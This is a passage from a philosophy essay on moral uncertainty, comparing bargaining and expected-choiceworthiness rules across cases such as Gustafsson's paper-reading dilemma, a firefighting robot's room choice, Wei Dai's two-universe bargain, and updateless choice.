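Under decisionism, two people with the same credences who face the same choices may have to act differently because one can plan more at once. Suppose Jenny also has to choose between two jobs. On utilitarianism, working in vaccine research is better than working at her family's firm by 400. On commonsense morality, the family firm is better by 1. Jenny can combine all three choices in one plan, but a weaker planner in the same position can combine only the choices about killing and donating, so she lets the two die and funds extinction work.

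The disagreement point is again an even lottery between each theory's favourite plan, which now has an expected score of 200 on utilitarianism and 0.5 on commonsense morality. These are the two best plans, measured as gains over that point:

| Plan | Utilitarian gain | Commonsense gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let two die, fund extinction work, vaccine job | 209 | 8.5 | 1,776.5 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless, vaccine job | 190 | 9.5 | 1,805 |

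Under the Nash rule, Jenny should now give the money to the homeless, although the vaccine job has nothing to do with the donation. The rule compares proportional gains. The job already produces such a large gain on utilitarianism that funding work on extinction risk adds only 10% to it, while funding the homeless adds almost 12% to the gain on commonsense morality.

Jenny and the weaker planner are equally able to make either donation. This weakens the defence that what people ought to do often depends on what they can do, as when a doctor has to help an injured stranger in ways that other people don't. The larger plan is also no safer a guide to what a lifetime bargain would recommend. If Jenny could include a fourth choice, with 400 at stake according to commonsense morality and 1 according to utilitarianism, the verdict would switch back to extinction work. Decisionism gives her a reason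 to stop at a certain size, but not to think that a slightly larger plan would give the same advice.

It is also unclear how much a person can decide at once, because she can sometimes decide on a plan without thinking through its parts. She can decide today to give away a tenth of her income for life, or to follow MEC for life at an exchange rate of one to one. The second decision is a complete policy, since it gives an action for every situation and every set of credences, apart from ties. If decisions like this count, Jenny can choose a complete policy after all, and her theories could bargain over the exchange rate, although she would still have to forecast where each rate would lead. If they don't count, decisionism needs an account of deciding that excludes them without excluding ordinary long-term commitments. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the details of "being able to decide" open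 and are cautiously optimistic that some version will work.

### Where one plan ends and another begins

Suppose Kira makes a new plan every quarter. The office lunch in March and her birthday in April fall in different plans, so neither plan can include the swap, and she serves pork pies at the office. If her quarters started a month later, her plans would be just as long, but both meals would fall in the same plan and she would serve curry.

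Decisionism doesn't limit plans to calendar periods, since in March Kira can already decide about April. But the period her plans cover moves forward with time, so by April the plans she can decide on no longer include the lunch. If her theories' representatives bargain again with nothing else to trade, and her friend has persuaded her, she orders the curry. Human Welfare's representative would foresee this in March and refuse the swap. So a limited plan has to stay in force until its bargains are complete, even though Kira could decide on a different one.

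Choices outside the plan also affect the bargains inside it. Lloyd notes that if the person in his two-budget example expects further choices, her theories have to negotiate over those too. A representative who expects to need a favour next year will hold something back today. Kira could end the plan early and estimate how well each theory will do afterwards, but the estimate would depend on all the later bargains. Lloyd accepts this complexity because he offers his theory as a standard for judging choices. He leaves the search for a simpler procedure that approximates it to future research.

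Plant's representatives handle the boundary between plans informally, by owing each other favours. In one of his cases, someone has 60% credence in a theory that permits eating meat and 40% in a theory on which it is seriously wrong. The first theory's representative could insist on meat, but she agrees to a salad and asks for something in return later, perhaps more charity work. Plant compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players cooperate because they will meet again. A favour can carry over from one plan to the next because nobody has to specify it in advance.

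In a real repeated game, though, a player who has been cheated can retaliate. Kira's imaginary representatives can do so only if she chooses to let past favours count, and then she needs some record of what they owe each other. The simplest record is the exchange rate from her last plan. If she keeps March's one-to-one rate, she orders the pie in April without having to remember the lunch. But then she is using MEC with fixed rates and no longer needs new bargains.

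### Reopening a plan

One question Newberry and Ord leave open is when to repeal a policy. Lloyd proposes that when a person's credences or evidence change, she should ask what her theories would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This imagined bargain covers the choices she has already made as well as the one she now faces.

If Kira's friend persuades her and she reopens the bargain over both meals at her new credences, the Nash rule still selects curry for the office and pie for her birthday. If she reopens it for the dinner alone, Animal Welfare has the larger share and she orders the curry. So even if she may reopen the plan, what she should eat depends on whether the March lunch is still part of the bargain.

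Lloyd's method can also defeat the purpose of a contract. In his insurance case, one theory's representative gives up her half of today's budget in exchange for 75.21 units of a later budget that may not arrive, to be spent on the option she prefers. If that budget arrives, Lloyd has the person imagine having known this all along, and the payout falls to 55.04 units. If the representative had expected the smaller payout, she would have valued the contract at about −33, compared with 0 for no contract, and refused to sign. Lloyd avoids this by stipulating that the representatives believe their contracts will hold.

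Lloyd adds that what the person actually did in the past makes no difference to what she should do now. Suppose Kira broke the bargain in March and served the pies. On his view, she should still order the pie in April. He argues that Animal Welfare still got what the bargain promised in one sense, because curry was the appropriate order in March and we can reproach her for not serving it. That might satisfy an imaginary representative of the theory. But according to Animal Welfare, what matters is what happens to animals, and Kira has now ordered fifty-one portions of pork.

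## Whether separate choices lead to sure losses when credences change

When Kira chooses her two meals separately, she misses a trade between them. Gustafsson found a similar loss in a case with only one choice, so he gave up My Favourite Theory, which he had defended in 2014.

### A paper that supports one theory

A person has 0.5 credence in each of two theories. She hears that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, and she thinks the paper is equally likely to support either theory. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports by, say, 0.1. She will then choose between going "up" and going "down", and the scores depend on which theory the paper supports.

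| The paper supports | Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | Up | 5 | 1 |
| First theory | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Second theory | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Second theory | Down | 4 | 4 |

Gustafsson calls this Case Two. Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up in either situation, because she has 0.6 credence in the theory that the paper supports, and that theory ranks going up above going down. By Bayes's rule, the paper has a 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6 chance of supporting whichever theory is true. Always going up, one of her four possible plans, therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. Always going down has an expected value of 4 on each theory.

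| If the paper supports the first theory | If it supports the second theory | First theory expects | Second theory expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up | Down | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down | Up | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down | Down | 4 | 4 |

Going up amounts to a bet that the paper supports the true theory. She gains one unit by that theory's standards if it does and loses three if it doesn't, so the bet is worth making only if the paper is right more than 75% of the time. She thinks it is right 60% of the time. A paper that moved her credence by 0.3 would be right 80% of the time, and always going up would then have an expected value of 4.2 by each theory's standards. The loss therefore occurs only when the shift is smaller than 0.25.

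Gustafsson's objection relies only on what he calls the Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance. Under this principle, a person doesn't follow an available plan if another available plan is better in expectation on every theory in which she has positive credence. A plan is available if she can intentionally follow it. A stronger version also rules out a plan if some alternative is better in expectation on at least one of these theories and worse on none. Gustafsson thinks this stronger version may be as close as anyone can get to MEC without comparing theories.

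The case for the principle is that the person is morally uncertain about which column of the table is correct, and 4 is more than 3.4 in both. This makes the objection harder to resist than the usual complaint that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes. If a critic says that three units on one theory outweigh one unit on the other, a defender can reply that the two theories' units can't be compared. That reply doesn't work in Case Two, where the objection compares scores only within each theory.

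The loss is certain only in expectation, since going up gives her 5 instead of 4 if the paper supports the true theory. But in a money pump, she pays and gets nothing in return however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts the cycles that My Favourite Option produces as an even worse failure.

### Other rules that ignore the stakes

Under several other rules, she goes up in both situations. One is the Borda rule, adapted from an eighteenth-century voting method. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every available option ranked below it and loses one point for every option ranked above it. The rule weights these points by her credence in each theory and adds them up. The next table shows how each rule scores the options when she has 0.6 credence in the theory that the paper supports.

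| Rule | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Option (chance of being right) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda rule | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Range normalisation (best option 1, worst 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance normalisation (mean 0, variance 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The rules agree because they all ignore how much better one option is than the other. Without an exchange rate between theories, we can rescale any theory so that it gives the better of two options a score of 1 and the worse a score of 0. A difference of one unit then becomes the same as a difference of three, so the choice can depend only on the credences. Gustafsson concludes that any rule of this kind that also respects decision-tree separability will go up in both situations, since it is hard to see what it could do except follow the more probable theory.

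It has a few other options, but they don't help much. It could toss a coin weighted by credence, as the Nash rule does in a choice like this. The expected value on each theory is then 3.64, which is still less than 4. Or it could favour one theory, say by following the first unless the second has more than 70% of her credence. That rule avoids the loss in Case Two. But suppose she starts with 0.3 credence in the first theory, and the paper will move this to 0.4 or 0.2. She again goes up in both situations, and the expected values on the two theories are about 3.67 and 3.29 instead of 4.

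Scoring the options against a larger set doesn't solve the Borda rule's problem either. If the set contains all possible options, infinitely many may be better than a given option and infinitely many worse, in which case the rule has to subtract infinity from infinity. If the set contains the four plans, the rule chooses the plan of always going down, but it then violates separability, as range normalisation did when Kira applied it to whole plans.

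The objection from plan dominance doesn't apply to the Borda rule in the cases that suit the rule best. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that voting rules are a natural fit for moral theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. For such a theory, the numbers 3.4 and 4 have no meaning. The theory doesn't determine whether a middling outcome for certain is better than a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. But with only two options, the Borda rule is the same as majority voting, so its choices between pairs of Kira's three charities can still form a cycle.

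### Why no constant exchange rate gives the same result

Under MEC with a constant exchange rate, she never goes up in both situations. Suppose one unit of the second theory is worth k units of the first. If the paper supports the first theory, going up gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3 × k, so she goes up only if k is less than 0.5. If the paper supports the second theory, going up gains 0.6 × k and loses 0.4 × 3, so she goes up only if k is more than 2, and k cannot meet both conditions.

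| Value of one second-theory unit, in first-theory units | If the paper supports the first theory | If it supports the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Up | Down |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Down | Down |
| More than 2 | Down | Up |

Someone who always goes up therefore acts as if her exchange rate were more than four times as high in one situation as in the other. Under range normalisation, a second-theory unit counts for a third of a first-theory unit if the paper supports the first theory, and for three if it supports the second. Kira's rates shifted in the same way when she rescaled her theories at each meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Andrew Sepielli with this objection to range normalisation.

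So changes in credence cause the loss when the person also changes how she trades off the theories, but not on their own. The paper gives her no reason to change that trade-off, because it is evidence about which theory is true, not about how the theories' units compare.

A different paper could give her such a reason. If there is a universal scale of choiceworthiness, the paper might support an amplified version of one theory, on which everything matters more. She could then follow MEC and go up in both situations. This plan would not be dominated, because the amplified versions count as separate theories and, on at least one of them, the expected value of always going up is more than 4.

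### Stakes that don't depend on the news

In Case Two, oddly, a philosophy paper determines which options its reader will face. In Gustafsson's Case Four, the reader reads the paper first, and then an unrelated 50–50 event determines which of two choices she faces.

| Coin | Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 7 | 1 |
| Heads | Down | 6 | 6 |
| Tails | Up | 1 | 7 |
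| Tails | Down | 6 | 6 |

Suppose again that the paper moves her credence by 0.1. Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up on heads if the paper supports the first theory, goes up on tails if it supports the second, and otherwise goes down. If the first theory is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, in which case she scores 7 on heads and 6 on tails, averaging 6.5. If the paper supports the second theory instead, she scores 6 on heads and 1 on tails, averaging 3.5. Her expected score is therefore 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3. It is the same if the second theory is true. If she always went down, her expected score would be 6 under either theory.

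My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the two kinds of normalisation give the same plan, because she still has only two options at a time. Again, no constant exchange rate between the theories fits this plan. Going up on heads when the paper supports the first theory requires a second-theory unit to be worth less than 0.3 first-theory units, but going up on tails when the paper supports the second theory requires that unit to be worth more than 3.3.

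A connection between moral and factual beliefs, like the one in Case Two, also causes problems for philosophers who think that what a person ought to do doesn't depend on her moral beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Podgorski argues that ignoring moral beliefs in such cases sometimes means choosing an act that is certain to be morally worse than another.

### Two ways of supposing that a theory is true

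The figure of 3.4 assumes a 0.6 chance that the paper supports whichever theory is true. Someone might object that the truth of a moral theory has no effect on what philosophers publish, so if the chance of a paper supporting the first theory is 0.5, it should stay at 0.5 when we suppose that theory is true.

This objection replaces conditionalising (updating by Bayes's rule) with imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1976. Imaging on a theory moves the probability of each possible world where the theory is false to the most similar world where it is true. That world presumably contains the same paper, so the chance stays at 0.5.

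Imaging doesn't help My Favourite Theory. In Case Two, the expected value of always going up is now 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 on each theory, so the gap is wider than before. But MEC would also violate a dominance principle based on imaging, as the earlier example with options A to D showed. Gustafsson calls that example Case Three and rejects the principle because of it, assuming that MEC is plausible when theories share a scale.

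We can reject the imaging principle without assuming anything about MEC, for the same reason that a person shouldn't turn down Lloyd's free and infallible oracle. In Case Two, the principle would forbid always going up even if the paper were going to raise the agent's credence in the theory it supports to 0.99.

### Whether a dominated plan is anyone's fault

Someone who chooses one action at a time may reply that rationality applies to choices, not plans. In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) reconstructs the argument this person would have to resist. In this argument, your preferences lead you, step by step, through a series of actions when you would rather have performed a different series. It seems that you will do something you ought not to do whatever you choose, because you will either refuse a step you ought to take or complete a series you ought to avoid. Rational people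 don't do what they ought not to do, so your preferences must be irrational.

Hedden rejects the argument because he doesn't count such a series as an option. He adds that philosophers apply the argument selectively. In a puzzle he borrows, Satan offers you infinitely many slices of apple, one after another. You will go to hell if you eat infinitely many slices and to heaven otherwise. No single slice makes the difference, so you eat each one and go to hell. Yet philosophers are reluctant to conclude that your preferences were irrational.

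Case Two suits this defence even better than a money pump does, because the person makes only one choice. "Always going up" describes what she would do in two situations, only one of which will happen. Once she has read the paper, the average of 3.4 includes a situation that she knows didn't occur. She then faces an ordinary conflict in which one theory ranks up higher and the other ranks down higher. Gustafsson considers the related worry that she has no choice to make when the plan begins, and answers that we could add a choice between this decision tree and another just like it. This doesn't answer Hedden, who would say that she can't decide in advance to go down unless that decision would settle what she does later.

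But we can restate the objection with only one decision. Suppose she will be out of reach when the paper appears and must leave the choice to one of two assistants. Ann will follow whichever theory the paper supports, while Ben will go down regardless. Every theory ranks hiring Ben above hiring Ann, even if hiring him loses half a unit of value on each theory's scale. So if she applies My Favourite Theory to the hiring decision, she must accept that loss to avoid an assistant who applies My Favourite Theory. If she used MEC with a constant exchange rate, she would be happy with an assistant who used it too.

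Hedden can agree that Ann's employer should hire Ben and still deny that Ann is irrational. At twenty, Parfit's nobleman would have hired someone to block his gift at sixty, and that doesn't make him irrational at sixty. But the nobleman expects his values to change, whereas Ann starts with the same credences as her employer and then learns something relevant. If you would rather not leave a decision to someone who shares your opinions and has better evidence, the rule that person uses is probably flawed.

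Giving up norms for plans also removes some of the support for other principles. Hedden lists David Lewis's argument for updating by Bayes's rule among the arguments that rely on such norms. Lewis argues that anyone who updates differently will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives an argument of the same general kind for a version of Independence, the principle that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to one between Y and Z with the same chance of Z. So someone who dismisses Case Two because it concerns plans needs other reasons to update and weigh risks in the standard way. If she has none, she can instead dispute the figure of 3.4.

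The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Gustafsson's result among the substantial difficulties for My Favourite Theory. Someone who still wants to avoid exchange rates could use the moral marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, in which theories' representatives bargain over any plan the person can decide on. Before the paper appears, each representative expects 3.7 from an even lottery between their two favourite plans and 4 from always going down, so they agree on always going down. If they bargain only after the paper appears, they have nothing to trade, and going up has the better chance of winning the lottery. The marketplace therefore avoids the loss only if the person decides before the paper appears and then keeps to that decision.

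### Credences that differ between options

Hedden's defence doesn't cover a loss within a single choice. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes one that occurs under MEC itself, even though the exchange rate stays constant. The paper concerns AI agents that have to respect many people's moral views. In its model, the credence in a theory represents the share of people who endorse it. This credence can differ between options, because a theory's verdict may be more reliable for some options than for others.

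Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. FROBO can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, saving the left room scores 1 and saving the right room scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, which uses moral rules where they exist and calculates consequences otherwise, the left room scores 4 and the right room scores 3. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin, so its value must be calculated.

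The initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. Because FROBO has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind each calculated score by 0.1. They leave the credence behind the rule-based score unchanged, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1.

| Room | Act utilitarianism: credence and score | Two-level utilitarianism: credence and score | Expected choiceworthiness |
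|---|---|---|---|
| Left (insulin) | 0.6 and 1 | 0.4 and 4 | 2.2 |
| Right (patient) | 0.13 and 0 | 0.87 and 3 | 2.61 |

FROBO goes to the right room, although the left room scores higher on both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires any option scoring higher than another on every theory to rank higher in the combined ranking too.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation follows from two conditions. First, whenever one theory scores option A higher than the same or another theory scores option B, some credences for the two options make the rule prefer A. Second, the context can turn the initial credences into any others. MEC meets the first condition. Multiplying the credences, as in the example, meets the second, and so does another method they propose, which caps each credence at the lowest reliability score that applies.

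They don't think this is a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when we combine the groups. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher share of male applicants than female applicants overall, even though women had the higher admission rate in several departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, each theory scores the left room higher, but the right room's average depends mostly on the theory that gives higher scores.

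This comparison seems to count against them. The overall admission rates were a poor guide to how individual departments treated women, as the university found by looking at each department separately. If we look at FROBO's theories separately, both favour the left room.

FROBO's choice also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Suppose we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, making them 4 and 3. The theory still prefers the left room by one unit, but the expected totals are now 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, so FROBO goes left. Under ordinary MEC, this change would make no difference, because each theory has the same credence for every option and so every option's total would rise by the same amount. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore needs a zero point for each theory as well as an exchange rate between theories.

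FROBO has good reason to doubt its calculations, but its doubts are about facts, such as how long the blockade will last. They don't make act utilitarianism less likely to be true when the robot considers one room than when it considers the other. FROBO could instead lower the score each theory gives to saving the insulin, to allow for the chance that the blockade will end soon. If those scores fall far enough, both theories will favour the right room, and FROBO can save the patient without overriding either theory.

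## Whether earlier bargains should bind later choices

In Gustafsson's Case Two, it is better to bargain in advance and keep the bargain. In 2014 Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, described an old bargain that looks much harder to keep.

### Wei Dai's two universes

According to Dai, the best current guess is that the universe can support only about 10^120 computing operations before life becomes impossible. People once thought there might be no limit. Dai imagines two people at a time when the question was open. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the next few years. Both think the universe is equally likely to be small, with 10^120 operations, or unimaginably larger.

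They make a deal. If the universe is small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it is large, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Tom accepts because a large universe has so much more potential value that he badly wants any extra money there.

Delegates in a moral parliament would make the same kind of deal. Those who care about vast futures would give up votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Since our universe now seems small, they would have hardly any votes left, so the person they represent should mostly stop caring about the distant future. Dai found that he still cared, even when he pretended to be certain the universe was small. He asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made such a deal, and whether they should make similar deals from now on.

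In an invented example, Nadia has 0.5 credence in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in egoism. She will soon learn whether the universe is large or small, and she thinks the two are equally likely whichever theory is true. She will then have 100 units of money to divide between protecting humanity's future and enjoying herself. On egoism, a unit spent on herself is worth 1 in either universe. On total utilitarianism, a unit spent on the future is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one. If her theories don't bargain, she divides the money equally, in line with her credences. If they bargain before she learns the universe's size, with this equal division as the disagreement point, the Nash rule gives the second row of the table.

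| | Spent on the future if large | Spent on the future if small | Utilitarianism expects | Egoism expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 50 | 50 | 25,025 | 50 |
| Bargain in advance | about 75 | 0 | about 37,500 | about 62.5 |

The bargain raises expected value by a quarter or more on both theories. But if the universe turns out to be small, Nadia spends nothing on the future, even though she still has 0.5 credence in a theory on which the future matters more than anything else she could spend on.

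The gains from the bargain are about 12,500 units on utilitarianism and 12.5 on egoism, so one egoist unit counts for about 1,000 utilitarian units. Suppose Nadia had also planned for the chance of hearing a strong argument for utilitarianism, a chance too remote to affect this exchange rate. In the small universe, she would start spending on the future only if the argument raised her credence in utilitarianism above 99.9%.

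One reply to Dai was that a person should care less about the future anyway once she learns that less is at stake. This is true under MEC for many exchange rates. If an egoist unit counts for 30 utilitarian units, Nadia spends everything on the future in the large universe and nothing in the small one, just from comparing the stakes. But under MEC with a fixed rate, her choice in the small universe doesn't depend on what she could have done in a large one. It does depend on this in the bargain, because the possibility of a large universe raises utilitarianism's expected gain, which lowers the weight of a utilitarian unit everywhere. Normalising the theories over all possible options could have the same effect, because options in large universes would widen the spread of utilitarian scores.

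Another reply was that the person might be unable to keep her side of the deal. If the universe had been large, she might have tried to give up nearly everything for the distant future, worn herself out, and achieved no more than before. The utilitarian delegates would then have had no reason to give up anything in the small universe. This limits what the delegates can promise, but the puzzle remains, since Nadia could surely manage to spend 75 units instead of 50.

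### Lloyd's repair

Lloyd replied to Dai in a 2022 discussion of Plant's essay on bargaining. He accepted the worry, describing it as the danger that the "dead hand" of a person's past evidence will govern her. Suppose two of her theories make a contract that favours the less probable theory if an outcome that looks unlikely happens. She then learns that her evidence was poor and that the outcome has happened. It seems odd that, because she used to be badly informed, she should now follow a theory she mostly disbelieves.

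His repair is for Nadia to honour the contracts her theories would have made earlier if she had had her current empirical evidence. Once she knows that the universe is small, she asks what her two theories would have agreed to if she had always known this. They would have had nothing to trade, because she can't spend the same unit on both the future and herself. So she spends 50 units on the future, and she does the same, for the same reason, if the universe is large.

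The repair therefore cancels Nadia's bargain completely, but other bargains survive it. The contract in Lloyd's case with two budgets survives because both budgets arrive as expected, and Jenny's trade between the killing and the donation survives because she faces both choices. Lloyd's insurance contract survives with a smaller payout. In general, a bargain survives to the extent that the theories would still have favored it given how things turned out. Trades between two choices in the actual world can meet this condition, but a trade between two ways the world might have been usually can't, because only one of them is actual.

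However, Nadia can see before she learns the size of the universe that the repair will leave her with the first row of the table, which is worse on both theories than the second. Dai had noticed this difficulty in the discussion of his post. If a person forbids trades between her theories, she will probably end up choosing options that every theory ranks no higher than some alternative. If she allows them, she faces his puzzle. Lloyd allows trades between choices but in effect forbids them between possible states of the world.

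Lloyd's defence is that a theory shouldn't benefit today from the person's earlier ignorance. But all insurance depends on someone benefiting from earlier ignorance. When a house doesn't burn down, the insurer keeps the premium, and nobody thinks the owner should get it back because she now knows she didn't need the policy. The better defence may be that the owner made a promise to a real insurer, while Nadia's egoism delegate is imaginary.

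In his reply to Dai, Lloyd mentioned only empirical evidence, but his full theory also uses the person's present credences. If an argument raises Nadia's credence in utilitarianism to 0.8, she spends 80 units on the future, even in the small universe. She responds much sooner than she would under a rule that requires 99.9%. Using present credences also means the repair can't prevent losses like the one in Case Two, where the theories have nothing to trade once the paper has appeared.

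In Nadia's case, decisionism probably has the same effect as Lloyd's repair. Kaczmarek and colleagues count only the plans a person can decide on in her present situation. Once Nadia knows that the universe is small, she has nothing left to decide about what to do in a large one.

### Resolute choice

Someone who thinks Nadia should keep the bargain can appeal to resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book. McClennen compares resolute choosers with myopic ones and with "sophisticated" ones, who predict their later choices. Ulysses, for example, knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. A myopic Ulysses sails on and is wrecked. A sophisticated Ulysses pays his men to tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses sits at the tiller and ignores the song, so he avoids the rocks without having to pay his men.

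McClennen's argument is mainly about what people lose by not being resolute. People who can't rely on their own resolve have to spend money and effort restraining themselves, or give up plans that need their later cooperation. They regret these losses both when they plan and when they act. This suggests testing whether to keep a plan by asking if the person can defend it from both points of view.

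Kira's swap passes this test, even if her friend has persuaded her by April. If she is someone who keeps such bargains, she serves curry in March and eats the pie in April, which scores 9 on each theory. Otherwise, she serves pies in March and eats curry in April, which scores 1 on each. In April she can see that, on both theories, things have gone better than they would have without her resolve.

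Nadia's bargain fails McClennen's test if the universe is small. Keeping it moves 50 units from the future to herself, which is better on egoism and worse on utilitarianism, and nothing else in her universe makes up for the loss. She can defend the plan only from the point of view she had before she knew which universe she was in. McClennen's test and Lloyd's repair therefore give roughly the same results, although McClennen recommends keeping plans and Lloyd recommends asking what one would have agreed to with today's knowledge.

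Gustafsson's two objections to resolute choice are that it ignores moral evidence and leaves the authority of one moment unexplained. He applies them to a version of My Favourite Theory that uses the rule once, to choose a whole plan. In Case Two, that version avoids going up in both situations, because the person's favourite at the start would be one of two equally probable theories, each of which recommends going up in one situation and down in the other. But she then follows that theory even if the paper supports the other one.

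The objection about evidence is weaker against a complete policy that has a branch for each credence update. As derived earlier, a person following such a policy weighs the theories by her updated credences, so she doesn't ignore the evidence. She may still respond to it very slowly, as Nadia does in the small universe.

The objection about authority is as strong as before, because the exchange rates depend on when the person chose her policy. Suppose Nadia has a twin with the same credences and evidence, who first considered the question only after learning that the universe was small. The twin spends 50 units on the future and Nadia spends none. It is hard to believe that both are right when they differ only in when they first considered the question.

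### Updateless choice

One way to treat the twins alike is to ignore whether either of them ever made a plan. In updateless choice, a person follows the policy she would have picked using her prior, meaning the probabilities she had, or should have had, before receiving any evidence. A resolute chooser keeps a plan she actually made, whereas an updateless chooser acts as if she had made the best plan at the outset, even if she never thought about it. Both twins would then spend nothing on the future in the small universe. Dai had this reasoning in mind when he asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made a deal.

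The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. If you update on that result, paying only costs you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless person pays.

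The AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, changes the example to make paying less attractive. (UDT is Dai's updateless decision theory.) Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless person who can afford it keeps paying forever. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed.

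He thinks this points to a conflict between updateless choice and learning. To learn about the world, an agent must start with a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange possibilities. An updateless agent never stops taking those possibilities into account. Suppose its prior gave a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who greatly reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent might then refuse to pay Omega on Earth to collect a reward from lizards that it knows don't exist. The LessWrong reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* likewise says that updateless decision theory works well in well-defined problems but "in some senses, does not learn".

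As one remedy, Demski considers letting the agent act on an old prior for a while but requiring it to update on each piece of evidence eventually. Nadia would keep her bargain for some time after learning that the universe was small, then drop it. Demski doesn't fully endorse this rule, and it would be hard to say how long she should wait.

He also suggests that possible worlds should bargain with each other. Suppose Omega comes only five times, and you start with $500. The next table shows your final wealth in each world and the product of the two amounts.

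| Times you pay | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.2 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.1 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest if you pay twice. This is an appealing compromise, but it depends on a disagreement point of $0 in both worlds. If the disagreement point is refusing to pay, the tails world starts with $500 and can only lose money, so no bargain would benefit it. Demski acknowledges this and asks the reader to imagine that the payments are part of a larger bargain.

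The authority objection also applies to the prior. Using the prior avoids an arbitrary choice of which moment in a person's life counts, but she can still ask why her least informed opinions should determine her policy. In a dialogue Demski imagines, a critic answers that an agent must trust its own prior because it is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give. Demski replies that people often expect other beliefs, including their own later ones, to be more accurate than their current beliefs, even when they can't yet say what those other beliefs will be.

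### Local preferences

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has suggested that some trades between possible worlds go wrong because they treat several parties as one. He imagines a person who is two thirds committed to saving the world and one third committed to playing video games. She could be in any of five types of world. An hour of effort does five times as much good in type 5 as in type 1, and the other types are evenly spaced between them. If two parties, one for each commitment, bargain over all five types at once, she spends all her time saving the world in types 3, 4 and 5, and plays games all day in types 1 and 2.

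Garrabrant thinks this exploits the part of her that wants to play. That part wants to play in the world she is actually in and gains nothing from extra games in other worlds. He calls such preferences local. To respect them, he gives the wish to play five representatives, one for each type of world, who split its one-third share of the influence. The wish to save the world keeps a single representative, on the assumption that it matters equally in every type of world.

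| Type of world | Share of time spent saving it, one player | Share of time spent saving it, five local players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

In type 5 she still works more than the two thirds of her time that her commitments alone would suggest, but she keeps a fifth for games.

Egoism seems similarly local, so we can give Nadia's egoism two delegates, one for each universe. If the disagreement point is again an equal division, her bargain no longer happens, because the delegate for the large universe would give up money and the benefit would go to the other egoist delegate. If we instead measure each party's gain from zero, as Garrabrant does, Nadia spends two thirds of her money on the future in the large universe and still spends nothing on it in the small one. Splitting egoism protects her own interests in the large universe,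 but it doesn't address Dai's worry about the future of the small one.

To protect that future, Nadia would have to split utilitarianism too. Each possible universe would then have its own pair of delegates, and she would divide the money equally in either one. Garrabrant assumes that altruism isn't local, and asks why one should care more about this branch of quantum reality than about the others. That is a fair question if the other branches exist, but in Dai's case at most one of the two sizes is right. If the universe is small, nobody benefits from what Nadia would have spent in a large one. A utilitarian who cares about people who will actually exist might reasonably want a separate delegate for each size.

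### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) address a different weakness of early commitments. The agent may not have thought of everything when it commits, and they worry that future AI systems could rush into commitments before considering important possibilities.

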